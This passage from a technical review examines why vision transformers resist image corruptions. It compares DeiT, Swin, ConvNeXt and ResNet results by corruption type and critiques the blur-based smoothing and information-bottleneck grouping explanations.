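| VOLO-D1 | 46.8 | 43.7 | 39.0 and 42.9 |
| VOLO-D5 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 50.9 and 54.5 |

(VOLO is a transformer with an additional attention mechanism for fine detail.)

These results show that a network can become better at both using fine detail and resisting corruption. They don't rule out that smoothing protects a network, because training on perturbed images can improve robustness in other ways. High-frequency perturbations raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 82.0% to 83.0%, while low-frequency ones left it nearly unchanged at 81.9%.

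Results on data augmentation also suggest a link between better use of detail and more robustness. Bai, Yuan and colleagues found that, of three common augmentations, RandAugment helped ViT most on high-frequency images and CutMix helped least. In the 2021 comparison with DeiT-S, adding CutMix raised ResNet-50's corruption error. This evidence is only suggestive because the two experiments used different networks.

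Bai, Yuan and colleagues also report that the normally trained ViT-B was highly sensitive to high-frequency noise, which seems to contradict Park and Kim. Much of the conflict may come from the two groups defining high frequency differently. Bai, Yuan and colleagues show a 63 by 63 grid of frequencies centered on the lowest one, so the highest frequency along each axis is 31 cycles across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, that is about one cycle every seven pixels, roughly where Park and Kim's high-frequency range begins. ViT-B could be sensitive to these medium frequencies and still resist higher ones.

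### Adding blur to convolutional networks

If smoothing makes transformers robust, adding smoothing to convolutional networks should make them about as robust. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) provides the best measurements of this. Zhang mainly wanted to stop a network's predictions from changing when an image moves by a pixel or two, and tested corruption as a secondary question.

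Aliasing occurs when a network shrinks its feature map by keeping only every second value, and the values change too fast for this sampling to follow. The fast variation then shows up as false slow variation. Zhang illustrates the problem with the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, which keeps the larger value of each pair, gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the sequence by one place changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1.

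Zhang's remedy, BlurPool, takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then drops every second value. The two results become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which are much closer to each other. For strided convolutions, the network computes the convolution at every position, applies the activation function, and then blurs and drops values in the same way.

The blur filters have fixed weights, so they add no learned parameters. Zhang tried three in ResNet-50, with weights along each side proportional to [1, 1] (box), [1, 2, 1] (triangle) or [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] (binomial).

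| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Average corruption error (%) | mCE | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added blur | 76.2 | 60.6 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Box, 2 wide | 76.8 | 59.5 | 75.2 | 52.7 |
| Triangle, 3 wide | 76.8 | 58.4 | 73.7 | 54.2 |
| Binomial, 5 wide | 77.0 | 58.1 | 73.4 | 54.3 |

The widest filter lowered the average corruption error by 2.4 points and helped more with noise and pixelation than with most other corruptions. In the 2021 comparison, DeiT-S's error was 9.9 points lower than that of a conventionally trained ResNet-50, so blur closes about a quarter of that gap.

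However, the architecture seemed to explain a difference of only about three points in how much accuracy each network loses. Blur reduced the accuracy loss by about 1.5 points, from 36.7 to 35.2. It might therefore account for up to half of the architectural gap, if it helps a well-trained ResNet as much as an ordinary one. Strong augmentation could make some of that benefit redundant.

Without extra training data, switching from ConvFormer to CAFormer, which adds attention, lowered mCE by 2.4 to 4.3 points, or 5 to 8%. Blur lowered ResNet-50's mCE by a similar 3.0 points, but this was only a 4% reduction because ResNet-50 started with a much higher mCE.

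More blur might close more of the gap, because BlurPool acts at only a few places in the network, while a transformer has attention in every block. But the table gives little reason to expect that wider filters would do so. Increasing the filter width from two to three lowered the mCE by 1.5 points, while increasing it from three to five lowered it by only 0.3.

Park and Kim added a slightly different form of smoothing before each layer that shrinks the feature map. It squashes every value into a limited range and then averages each 2-by-2 neighbourhood:

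$$\text{Smooth}(z)=\text{Blur}\big(\text{ReLU}(\tau\tanh(z/\tau))\big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $\tau$, usually 10, is the upper limit. The smoothing made ResNet-18 more robust on CIFAR-100-C, though the gains appear only in charts. On clean ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 76.9%, almost the same improvement Zhang found.

They explain the benefit by comparing smoothing to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. Each point in the feature map acts as a small, noisy prediction, and averaging neighbouring points reduces the noise, though by less than if the points were independent. In their measurements, the smoothing layers lowered the variance of the feature maps.

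Park and Kim also argue that smoothing makes training easier because small changes to the network's weights then cause smaller changes in its error. Adding smoothing to ResNet-18 lowered both the training loss and the test error. In their later study of transformers, they found that ViT's error is also less sensitive to changes in its weights. Attention could therefore improve robustness by helping the network learn better features, even if it removes little noise from the test image. Better features would also improve accuracy on clean images, so this explains why a classifier would be better overall more readily than why it would be especially resistant to corruption.

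Blur doesn't help every network. Most CNNs apply normalisation and an activation function after each convolution, but some apply them before it. In a VGG-16 that applies them before, Park and Kim found that blur alone made predictions worse, while squashing followed by blur improved them. They found the same in several other networks, including one with BlurPool. Attention averages values that have passed through normalisation and a linear layer but no activation function, which is closer to the arrangement where blur alone made predictions worse. Gains from blurring an ordinary ResNet may therefore be a poor guide to what averaging does in a transformer.

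When Park and Kim added a single smoothing layer to ResNet-18, it helped most after the third of the four stages and least after the fourth. They attribute this to the global average pooling that follows the fourth stage.

Blur may do less than expected, partly because later layers can undo it. Azulay and Weiss (2018) found in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that anti-aliasing made ImageNet networks only slightly less sensitive to shifts. For unusual images, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the network's answer. They suggest that activation functions create new high frequencies after the blur, much as channel MLPs do in a transformer.

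*Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) addresses this weakness with an activation function that has a built-in low-pass filter, and with stronger blur in deeper layers. The method is again mainly meant to resist shifts, with ImageNet-C as an additional test.

In their 2022 study of robustness in vision transformers, Zhou and colleagues replaced average pooling with strided convolution in a version of ResNet-50, and its mCE fell from 63.1 to 61.6. The smoothing explanation would predict a rise, because average pooling always smooths, while a strided convolution can learn to smooth or sharpen.

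This is a single result, and the same paper's two mCE values for ConvNeXt-T also differ by about 1.5 points. Strided convolution has learned weights, so it may have learned to blur where that was useful. The result still shows that more built-in smoothing doesn't reliably reduce corruption error, even in a ResNet.

### Robust networks without a smoothing mixer

GFNet, which matches DeiT-S on ImageNet-C, is a more serious problem for the smoothing explanation. Its learned filters can weaken fine detail, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. A token mixer therefore doesn't have to compute an average for the network to be as robust as DeiT-S. GFNet might have learned to smooth anyway, which researchers could check by plotting the filters in each layer.

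The Robust-ResNets, which use ordinary convolution filters whose weights can be negative, also match DeiT-S. Their 16-pixel patches lowered corruption error about twice as much as BlurPool did in ResNet-50. Smoothing may well contribute to this gain, but the stem would be doing the smoothing, not the token mixer.

Some evidence suggests that smoothing by attention itself helps. In Park and Kim's tests on CIFAR-100-C, attention over 5-by-5 neighbourhoods was more robust than attention over 3-by-3 ones. An even average over 25 tokens leaves noise of variance $\sigma^2/25$, compared with $\sigma^2/9$ for nine tokens. But a wider neighbourhood also lets each token use more of the scene, which could explain the result without noise filtering.

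The simplest test would be to compare pooling with attention on ImageNet-C, since pooling smooths without choosing which tokens to average. A second test would be to add BlurPool to ConvFormer, because CAFormer already shows what attention achieves in that design. If blur lowered ConvFormer's error nearly as much as attention does, the evidence for smoothing would be much stronger than the ResNet-50 results provide.

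## Errors by type of corruption

If attention makes networks robust by smoothing features, transformers should do especially well on noisy images and gain little on blurred ones. Testing this requires separate results for each type of corruption, because an average over all types would hide the difference between noise and blur.

DeiT-S beats a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe by more on noise than on blur. However, its lead on snow and frost is as large as its lead on noise, and a better training recipe also improves a ResNet mainly on noise. Most of the transformer's lead disappears against ConvNeXt. The transformer's most consistent advantage is on glass blur, which coarse patches could explain equally well as attention.

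### What each explanation predicts

Smoothing should help most against noise. It should help little against blur, which has already removed fine detail, or against fog and reduced contrast, which add very little of it.

According to the grouping explanation, attention gathers tokens belonging to the same object. Attention should therefore help wherever object outlines survive, as they mostly do after changes in brightness or saturation, JPEG compression and mild pixelation. This prediction is less precise because fog or noise can leave an outline clear at one severity and hide it at another.

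Coarse patches are a third possible explanation. They average out noise and should also help against glass blur, which moves pixels by short distances. A convolutional network with the same patches should benefit too.

### Two pairs of networks

Zhou and colleagues report accuracy on 13 of the 15 standard corruptions and three of the extra ones. Two pairs of models in their results suit this test. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are similar in size, share a training recipe, and have clean accuracies of 79.9% and 79.0%. DeiT-B and ConvNeXt-B have 89 million parameters each, but ConvNeXt-B is two points more accurate on clean images (83.8% against 81.8%). The table gives accuracy in percent, and a positive gap means the transformer is more accurate.

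| Corruption | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Gap | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT-B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 42.2 | 57.2 | +15.0 | 65.5 | 64.9 | −0.6 |
| Shot noise | 41.0 | 54.7 | +13.7 | 63.7 | 61.2 | −2.5 |
| Impulse noise | 36.8 | 55.0 | +18.2 | 64.8 | 63.5 | −1.3 |
| Speckle noise (extra) | 50.3 | 60.8 | +10.5 | 66.7 | 65.7 | −1.0 |
| Defocus blur | 40.1 | 48.9 | +8.8 | 52.9 | 52.2 | −0.7 |
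| Glass blur | 27.2 | 38.1 | +10.9 | 39.2 | 43.6 | +4.4 |
| Motion blur | 42.1 | 52.6 | +10.5 | 59.6 | 56.7 | −2.9 |
| Gaussian blur (extra) | 42.2 | 51.7 | +9.5 | 55.2 | 55.1 | −0.1 |
| Snow | 38.5 | 55.1 | +16.6 | 59.2 | 59.7 | +0.5 |
| Frost | 42.3 | 60.7 | +18.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | +0.6 |
| Fog | 53.9 | 61.1 | +7.2 | 66.7 | 68.2 | +1.5 |
| Brightness | 71.6 | 73.6 | +2.0 | 77.8 | 76.2 | −1.6 |
| Contrast | 51.7 | 63.7 | +12.0 | 69.9 | 68.2 | −1.7 |
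| Saturation (extra) | 69.2 | 71.8 | +2.6 | 76.2 | 74.6 | −1.6 |
| Pixelation | 51.2 | 58.3 | +7.1 | 64.6 | 61.7 | −2.9 |
| JPEG compression | 59.3 | 64.0 | +4.7 | 68.9 | 66.9 | −2.0 |
| Average of the 16 | 47.5 | 58.0 | +10.5 | 63.4 | 62.7 | −0.7 |

(The paper prints an average of 50.6% for ResNet-50, which is what one gets by dividing the sum of its 16 accuracies by 15. The correct average widens DeiT-S's lead from 7.5 points to 10.5.)

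DeiT-S leads on every type. Raw gaps can mislead, though, because ResNet-50 loses only 7.4 points to changed brightness and so leaves little to gain there. A fairer measure is the share of ResNet-50's loss that DeiT-S avoids:

$$\text{share avoided} = 1 - \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy, for DeiT-S}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy, for ResNet-50}}$$

This is 34% to 41% for the three standard kinds of noise and 19% to 26% for blur, the order expected if attention helps by smoothing. But it is also 41% for contrast, 39% for snow and 48% for frost. Reducing contrast adds no fine detail for attention to average away, so something other than smoothing must help with that corruption.

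Normalisation is one possible reason ResNet-50 and DeiT differ on contrast. ResNet-50 rescales its features with statistics fixed during training, so a low-contrast image may produce unusually weak signals throughout the network. DeiT instead rescales each token using that token's own values, as does ConvNeXt, which slightly outperforms DeiT-B on contrast. No experiment here isolates the effect of normalisation.

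Grouping doesn't predict the results well either. DeiT-S avoids only 15% of the loss on brightness, 17% on saturation, 19% on JPEG compression and 22% on pixelation, the corruptions that best preserve outlines. Grouping could explain the results on snow and frost, which cover parts of an object but leave much of its outline visible. However, this wasn't an obvious prediction beforehand.

ConvNeXt-B is more accurate than DeiT-B on all four kinds of noise. Its higher clean accuracy explains most of this, since the two networks lose similar amounts of accuracy (18.3 points for ConvNeXt-B and 16.9 for DeiT-B on Gaussian noise). DeiT-B has a clear lead only on glass blur, whereas it should have a large lead on noise if smoothing by attention were the main cause of its robustness.

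### Swin and ConvNeXt

Malik and colleagues report errors for Swin and ConvNeXt on all 15 standard corruption types. Both networks use 4-pixel patches and a four-stage layout, so the token mixer accounts for more of the difference between them than it does between DeiT and ResNet. The table shows Swin's error minus ConvNeXt's, each as a percentage of ResNet-50's, so a negative number means Swin has the lower error.

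| Corruption | Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S | Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B | ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +21.3 | +8.5 | −1.5 | +14.7 |
| Defocus blur | +1.8 | −11.0 | +7.6 | −15.1 |
| Glass blur | +6.8 | +0.8 | +8.8 | −5.0 |
| Zoom blur | +10.8 | +9.1 | +13.2 | +2.4 |
| Frost | −16.4 | −16.4 | −12.1 | +11.4 |
| Fog | −29.4 | +1.1 | −22.6 | +5.9 |
| Contrast | +4.3 | +11.8 | +12.7 | +146.4 |
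| Elastic stretching | +5.3 | −5.7 | +7.3 | −25.4 |
| Pixelation | +26.9 | +29.2 | +35.5 | −55.0 |
| JPEG compression | +74.5 | +28.5 | +47.3 | +9.1 |

At all three model sizes, Swin is worse than ConvNeXt on JPEG compression, pixelation, contrast and zoom blur, and better on frost. On Gaussian noise, it is worse at two sizes and about equal at the third. Neither smoothing nor grouping predicts this pattern. The test images were unusually easy, which inflates these differences, so their direction is more reliable than their magnitude.

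Results on corrupted street scenes partly agree. Zhou and colleagues report an overlap score of 33.7 for Swin-T and 51.1 for ConvNeXt-T after JPEG compression, and Swin-T also trails by 7 to 14.5 points on noise. The two models score within about two points of each other on every kind of blur. Swin-T's advantage on frost doesn't recur, with Swin-T scoring 30.0 and ConvNeXt-T 35.1.

ViT-S has almost the opposite error profile to Swin. It is much better than ConvNeXt-T on pixelation and much worse on contrast. Both ViT-S and Swin mix tokens by attention, so attention in general can't explain either result. ViT-S's clean accuracy of 81.4% is high for a network of its size trained on ImageNet alone, so it may also have had more training data.

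### How training changes the pattern

Training can change results on individual corruptions more than the choice between attention and convolution does. Zhou and colleagues list a second set of results for the DeiT-B architecture, which appears once under the name ViT-B and again, with nearly the same numbers, under DeiT-B. Compared with the DeiT-B in the table above, the model in this second set is 15.9 points worse on contrast and 10.0 points worse on Gaussian noise, but 10.0 points better on pixelation. All three differences are larger than any gap between DeiT-B and ConvNeXt-B. Training is the most likely cause, since the architecture is the same. The model's strengths and weaknesses also resemble those of ViT-S in the tests by Malik and colleagues.

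Convolutional networks show a similar effect. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) lists results for a ResNet-50 with an average accuracy of 39.2% on corrupted images, which is typical of conventional training. The ResNet-50 of Zhou and colleagues, trained with DeiT's recipe, does much better on noise but hardly better on most blurs:

| Corruption | ResNet-50, average 39.2% | ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | Difference |
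|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.2 | 42.2 | +13.0 |
| Impulse noise | 23.8 | 36.8 | +13.0 |
| Defocus blur | 38.8 | 40.1 | +1.3 |
| Glass blur | 26.8 | 27.2 | +0.4 |
| Motion blur | 38.7 | 42.1 | +3.4 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 51.2 | +6.4 |
| Frost | 38.1 | 42.3 | +4.2 |

The gain from one ResNet to the other is large on noise and small on blur, which is the pattern we would expect from smoothing by attention. The comparison is imperfect because two laboratories ran the tests and the second ResNet may also include layers that reweight its channels. But it means that a transformer's lead on noise is poor evidence for smoothing unless both networks were trained with the same recipe.

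The transformer in the 2022 study leads the conventional ResNet-50 by 32.7 points on Gaussian noise but only 5.4 on zoom blur. Benz and colleagues instead found a larger advantage for ViT on zoom blur and snow than on Gaussian noise. The results could differ because their ViT was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

Some augmentations in DeiT's recipe also resemble the corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich meant only for testing. RandAugment includes changes to brightness and contrast, and MixUp's blended images have something in common with fog. Training both networks in a comparison with this recipe can make both good at the same corruption and so hide a difference between them. This may be one reason the gaps on brightness are so small.

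*Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* reports results for a DeiT-S fine-tuned on images with adversarially chosen noise as well as the usual augmentations. Removing AutoAugment, a relative of RandAugment, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 62.5% to 58.8%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Removing random colour changes lowered ImageNet-C accuracy by only 0.4 points, perhaps because AutoAugment already included similar changes.

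The noise itself mainly improved accuracy on noisy images. Compared with fine-tuning DeiT-S without noise, adding it raised accuracy on the three kinds of noise from about 60% to 70%, judging by the overall averages. Accuracy on the other 12 types of corruption rose from 58.9% to 60.7%, although it fell slightly on fog.

### Adding convolution to DeiT-S

The same 2022 study also made DeiT-S's patches overlap by widening the stem filter by one pixel on each side, which lowered the mCE from 54.6 to 52.4. The study examined a larger overlap by corruption type and found that it helped particularly with noise, contrast and JPEG compression.

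In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) instead added convolution to the step that builds the queries, keys and values. Their network, FDT, builds these from three versions of the tokens: unchanged, after one small convolution and after two. Each block then selects which tokens to process, about half in the standard version, and passes the rest on unchanged. They trained FDT and DeiT-S three times each on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories.

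Averaged over the five severities, FDT was 6.0 points more accurate than DeiT-S on JPEG compression, 3.7 on snow and 2.5 to 3.0 on the three kinds of noise. It was 2.5 points worse on contrast, 1.9 on defocus blur and 1.7 on zoom blur. On defocus blur, FDT led by 1.4 points at the mildest severity and trailed by 5.0 at the strongest.

Akkaya and colleagues' results suggest that FDT's robustness comes from convolution rather than from token selection, which they suggest filters out irrelevant information. FDT classified 62.9% of corrupted images correctly when it used all tokens, compared with 57.8% for the standard version, which skips some tokens, and 56.0% for DeiT-S. Skipping tokens saved computation but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

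In both experiments, convolution helped a transformer with noise and JPEG compression, but the results for contrast conflicted. Swin's trouble with JPEG images may partly come from its lack of overlapping filters, which let ConvNeXt combine pixels across the borders of its small patches from the first block on. Adding a depthwise convolution to Swin-T's channel MLPs lowered its mCE from 62.0 to 55.3, three times the improvement in DeiT-S, but there is no breakdown by corruption type for Swin in the study.

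### What AlexNet's errors do to the gaps

The mCE's unequal weights can distort these patterns. DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 18.2 points on impulse noise and 4.7 on JPEG compression, so its lead on impulse noise is almost four times as large. Dividing by AlexNet's errors changes the leads to 19.7 and 7.7, which reduces that ratio to about two and a half. The mCE also slightly favours ConvNeXt-B over DeiT-B, because ConvNeXt-B leads on brightness and JPEG compression, two of the most heavily weighted types.

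### Glass blur and patch size

Full-attention transformers beat convolutional networks most consistently on glass blur. DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 10.9 points, and DeiT-B leads ConvNeXt-B by 4.4. On street scenes, DeiT-S scores 59.2 and ConvNeXt-T 49.1, although ConvNeXt-T is better on clean images. In tests by Malik and colleagues, ViT-S and ViT-B also have lower errors on glass blur than ConvNeXts of the same size.

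Swin doesn't share this advantage. Zhou and colleagues report that Swin-S classifies 34.8% of these images correctly, compared with 38.1% for the much smaller DeiT-S, even though Swin-S is more accurate on average. The reason could be Swin's narrow attention windows or its smaller patches. Most pixels that glass blur moves would stay inside the same 16-pixel patch in DeiT, but many more would cross into a neighbouring patch in Swin and ConvNeXt, which use 4-pixel patches.

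FAN-ViT's lead over FAN-Hybrid on glass blur is ambiguous in the same way, because FAN-ViT also has coarser patches. The Robust-ResNets could help separate the two explanations because they use 16-pixel patches but no attention. If they matched DeiT-S on glass blur, the patches would be enough to explain DeiT-S's advantage.

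## Visual grouping and the information bottleneck

Zhou and colleagues proposed the grouping explanation in 2022. It was poor at predicting which corruptions transformers handle best, but they offer other evidence for it. They found that a Vision Transformer's tokens gather into groups as they pass through the layers, and that injected noise fades over the same layers. They also derived a formula resembling self-attention from a theory of data compression, and designed a block to strengthen the grouping.

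Tokens seem to form groups, but this evidence doesn't show that grouping makes a network robust. Grouping and noise are only correlated, and the formula differs from real attention in an important way. The new block lowers corruption error a good deal, but it changes how the network processes channels and leaves the token mixer unchanged.

### Counting groups and following noise

To measure grouping, Zhou and colleagues compared every pair of tokens that came out of a block:

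$$S_{ij} = z_i^{\top} z_j$$

They then calculated the eigenvalues of this table, which give the strengths of the separate patterns in it, and estimated the number of groups by counting the eigenvalues above a threshold.

For example, if four tokens of length 1 are all at right angles to each other, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and there are four groups. If the tokens form two pairs, with identical tokens within each pair and a right angle between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and there are two groups. If all four tokens are the same, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and there is one group.

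The last case makes the count ambiguous, because the count falls both when tokens gather by object and when attention makes all tokens more alike, as the smoothing explanation predicts. Zhou and colleagues also sorted the tokens with spectral clustering, which uses the same table, and coloured them by group. The resulting pictures are better evidence of grouping by object than the count, but they cover only a few images.

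They fed Gaussian noise into the networks and tracked the size of the resulting features from block to block. In ViT-S, the noise shrank over the same middle blocks in which the number of groups fell. FAN-S, the network built from their new block, showed the same pattern more clearly. In ResNet-50, the noise shrank less overall. It shrank mainly where the network reduces its feature map and stayed level across ordinary convolution blocks.

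Any two quantities that fall with depth will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Much else changes over the 12 blocks of ViT-S, including how much of the image influences each token. Comparing networks could give better evidence. FAN-S is indeed more robust than ViT-S, but that is only one pair. The published counts don't include ResNet-50, so we can't tell from them whether its features form fewer groups.

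The size of the noise also means little without the size of the signal, because a layer that halves both the noise and the image's own features leaves their ratio unchanged. A better test would strengthen or weaken the grouping inside one trained network and measure how its accuracy on corrupted images changes.

### The bottleneck objective

To explain why attention would group tokens, Zhou and colleagues turned to the information bottleneck. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed it as a way to compress a signal $X$ into a short code $Z$ that still predicts a second variable $Y$. A transcript of speech is an example, since it discards the sound of the voice but keeps the words. The best code minimises

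$$I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The number $\beta$ sets how much prediction is worth relative to compression.

Zhou and colleagues take $X$ to be the noisy input and $Y$ to be its clean version $X'$. A code that did well on this objective would drop the noise and keep the image content.

The paper's introduction reverses the objective, describing it as minimising information about the class labels and maximising information about the raw input. A network trained this way would retain noise from the input and discard label information. The equation has the standard form, so the error doesn't affect the derivation.

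However, the equation in the main text sets $\beta$ to 1, which makes an empty code optimal. $Z$ depends on $X'$ only through $X$, so it can't hold more information about $X'$ than about $X$. The difference $I(X;Z)-I(Z;X')$ is therefore never negative, and a code that ignores the image brings it to zero. The appendix restores $\beta$, which has to be larger than 1 for the code to keep any useful information.

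### From a clustering step to a softmax

The derivation treats the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ as points to sort into clusters. Let $q(c\mid i)$ be the share of token $i$ that goes to cluster $c$. Tishby and colleagues showed that the best shares satisfy

$$q(c\mid i)=\frac{q(c)}{Z_i}\exp\!\big(-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}[\,p(x\mid i)\,\|\,q(x\mid c)\,]\big)$$

Here $q(c)$ is the size of the cluster as a fraction of all tokens, and $Z_i$ makes each token's shares add up to one. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small when the token and the cluster have similar distributions.

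Next, let each token be a narrow Gaussian cloud around its value $x_i$, and each cluster a Gaussian with centre $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Apart from a constant, the divergence becomes half a squared distance:

$$\tfrac12(x_i-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x_i-\mu_c)=\tfrac12 x_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i-\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i+\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every cluster, so it cancels when the shares are normalised to add up to one. The last term also cancels if all centres have the same length, measured by $\Sigma^{-1}$. If the clusters are equally large as well, only the middle term remains:

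$$q(c\mid i)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\beta\,\mu_{c'}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i)}$$

This is a softmax over dot products, as in attention. Each cluster then moves its centre to the average of its tokens, weighted by their shares:

$$\mu_c^{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_i q(c\mid i)\,x_i}{\sum_i q(c\mid i)}$$

In attention terms, the old centres $\mu_c$ act as keys, $\Sigma^{-1}x_i$ as queries and the tokens as values. The layer outputs the new centres. A stack of attention layers would then repeat the clustering step, gathering the tokens into ever tighter groups.

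The appendix by Zhou and colleagues follows this route but has $\log q(c)$ in place of $q(c)$. The logarithm of a fraction is negative, so a cluster with a quarter of the tokens would have its shares multiplied by −1.39. The logarithm seems to come from a variant that assigns each point to exactly one cluster, which *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering* (Strouse and Schwab, 2017) uses in a very similar set-up. The error is easy to repair by restoring $q(c)$, as *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot control that shares an author with the 2022 paper, does.

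### What the derivation assumes

Zhou and colleagues describe their assumptions as mild, but there are quite a few:

- Every token is a Gaussian cloud, and the clouds are very narrow.
- Every cluster is a single Gaussian, and all clusters have the same shape.
- All cluster centres have the same length, as measured by $\Sigma^{-1}$.
- The clusters are equally large, or learned weights make up for the differences.
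- There are as many clusters as tokens, and a linear function of the tokens supplies the old centres.

The grouping comes partly from the assumption that each cluster is a single Gaussian, and not from the bottleneck alone. Strouse and Schwab found that when the clouds around points are very narrow, most points don't overlap enough with their neighbours to share a cluster. Replacing a cluster's many narrow clouds with one broad Gaussian makes distance matter again, so nearby tokens end up together.

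Zhou and colleagues cite *Geometric Clustering using the Information Bottleneck method* (Still, Bialek and Bottou, 2003) for the claim that the bottleneck produces clustered codes. Strouse and Schwab showed that this earlier derivation contains fundamental errors. It gave the points no width, so different points never overlapped and the exact method would put each in its own cluster. The 2022 derivation avoids that mistake by using Gaussian clouds.

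The clean image $X'$ also no longer appears in the formula. The clustering step preserves information about where each observed token lies, including noise, and nothing in the formula separates noise from image content. Small random differences within a cluster average out, but noise strong enough to push a token towards the wrong centre puts it in the wrong group.

### How trained attention differs

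In the clustering formula, the shares of each input token add up to one over the clusters. In ordinary attention, the weights of each output add up to one over the input tokens. Suppose three tokens have exponentiated scores of 8, 8 and 1 for output A, and 2, 2 and 1 for output B:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering: share that goes to A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Clustering: share that goes to B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
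| Attention: weights used by A | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Attention: weights used by B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the upper half, each column adds up to one, while in the lower half, each row does. If token 3 is a badly damaged patch that matches neither output, attention can give it almost no weight in A. Clustering has to divide token 3's full weight between the outputs, and the token still makes up 24% of A's average after A's weights are divided by their total. Attention can therefore filter out bad tokens, unlike the clustering step.

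The matrix formula in the last line of the 2022 appendix leaves out a transpose, which hides this difference. Fu and colleagues write the softmax over clusters explicitly. Other researchers had already noticed the distinction and built networks around it. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) describes a module in which a few output vectors compete for each part of the input, with the weights for each part summing to one across the outputs. *kMaX-DeepLab* (2022), a paper on image segmentation, contrasts the softmax over image positions in attention with the choice among clusters in k-means, a standard clustering method.

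Doubly stochastic attention makes the weights in each row and each column of the attention matrix add up to one, so it includes the constraint from clustering. *Your Attention Matters* found it the most robust of five types of attention in a Vision Transformer. This result fits the clustering and smoothing accounts equally well. It fits smoothing because a doubly stochastic matrix can never increase the variation between tokens, whereas ordinary attention can do so by copying an outlier to many of them.

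Real transformer blocks also add the old token back to the result, whereas k-means replaces the old centre. They use several heads, follow attention with a channel MLP, and learn separate matrices for each layer, so successive layers don't repeat the same update. Most importantly, the usual training objective rewards correct classification and has no compression term. The derivation shows that a clustering step can look much like attention, but not that a trained transformer minimises the bottleneck objective.

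Zhou and colleagues interpret multiple heads as a mixture of bottlenecks, each for a different part of an object. With the total number of channels fixed, more heads made both their network and DeiT-Ti more robust, but clean accuracy fell when each head had too few channels. They found the best balance at 32 channels per head. But multiple heads could help for many other reasons, so this result doesn't specifically support the bottleneck interpretation.

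### The FAN block

If heads and channels specialise, a network could benefit from emphasising the useful ones. The fully attentional network (FAN) keeps self-attention between tokens and adds a second attention step between channels. With $Z$ as a table that has one row per channel and one column per token, the step is

$$\text{CA}(Z)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_Q'Z)(W_K'Z)^{\top}}{\sqrt n}\right)\text{MLP}(Z)$$

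The softmax here assigns a weight to every pair of channels. Channels that respond in the same places reinforce each other, while a channel that responds in unrelated places has less influence. Zhou and colleagues expected this to filter out irrelevant information.

The full table is expensive for wide networks, and the softmax leaves most channels with very small weights. Their efficient version instead gives each channel a single factor:

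$$\text{ECA}(Z)=\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{(W_Q'\,\sigma(Z))\,\sigma(\bar Z)^{\top}}{\sqrt n}\right)\odot\text{MLP}(Z)$$

$\bar Z$ is the average over all channels, which gives one number per token, and $\sigma$ is a softmax over the tokens. A channel gets a high factor if its pattern across the image, after a learned transformation, resembles the average pattern. The sigmoid keeps each factor between 0 and 1 without forcing the factors to sum to 1 across channels.

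Squeeze-and-excitation, an older method from convolutional networks, is simpler still. It averages each channel over the whole image and passes the averages $\bar x$ through two small learned layers:

$$s=\text{sigmoid}\big(U_2\,\text{ReLU}(U_1\bar x)\big)$$

The network then multiplies channel $c$ by $s_c$ at every position.

### Gains with the same token mixer

| Network | Channel processing | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | mCE |
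|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ordinary channel MLP | 79.9 | 58.1 | 56.2 |
| ViT-S | channel self-attention | 81.3 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| ViT-S | squeeze-and-excitation | 81.2 | 62.0 | 50.0 |
| ViT-S | efficient channel attention | 82.5 | 64.6 | 47.7 |
| Swin-T | ordinary channel MLP | 81.4 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
| Swin-T | FAN | not given | 59.4 | 54.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | ordinary channel MLP | 82.1 | 59.1 | 54.8 |
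| ConvNeXt-T | FAN | 82.5 | 60.8 | 53.1 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | ordinary | 79.0 | 43.9 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | squeeze-and-excitation | 79.8 | 50.1 | 63.1 |

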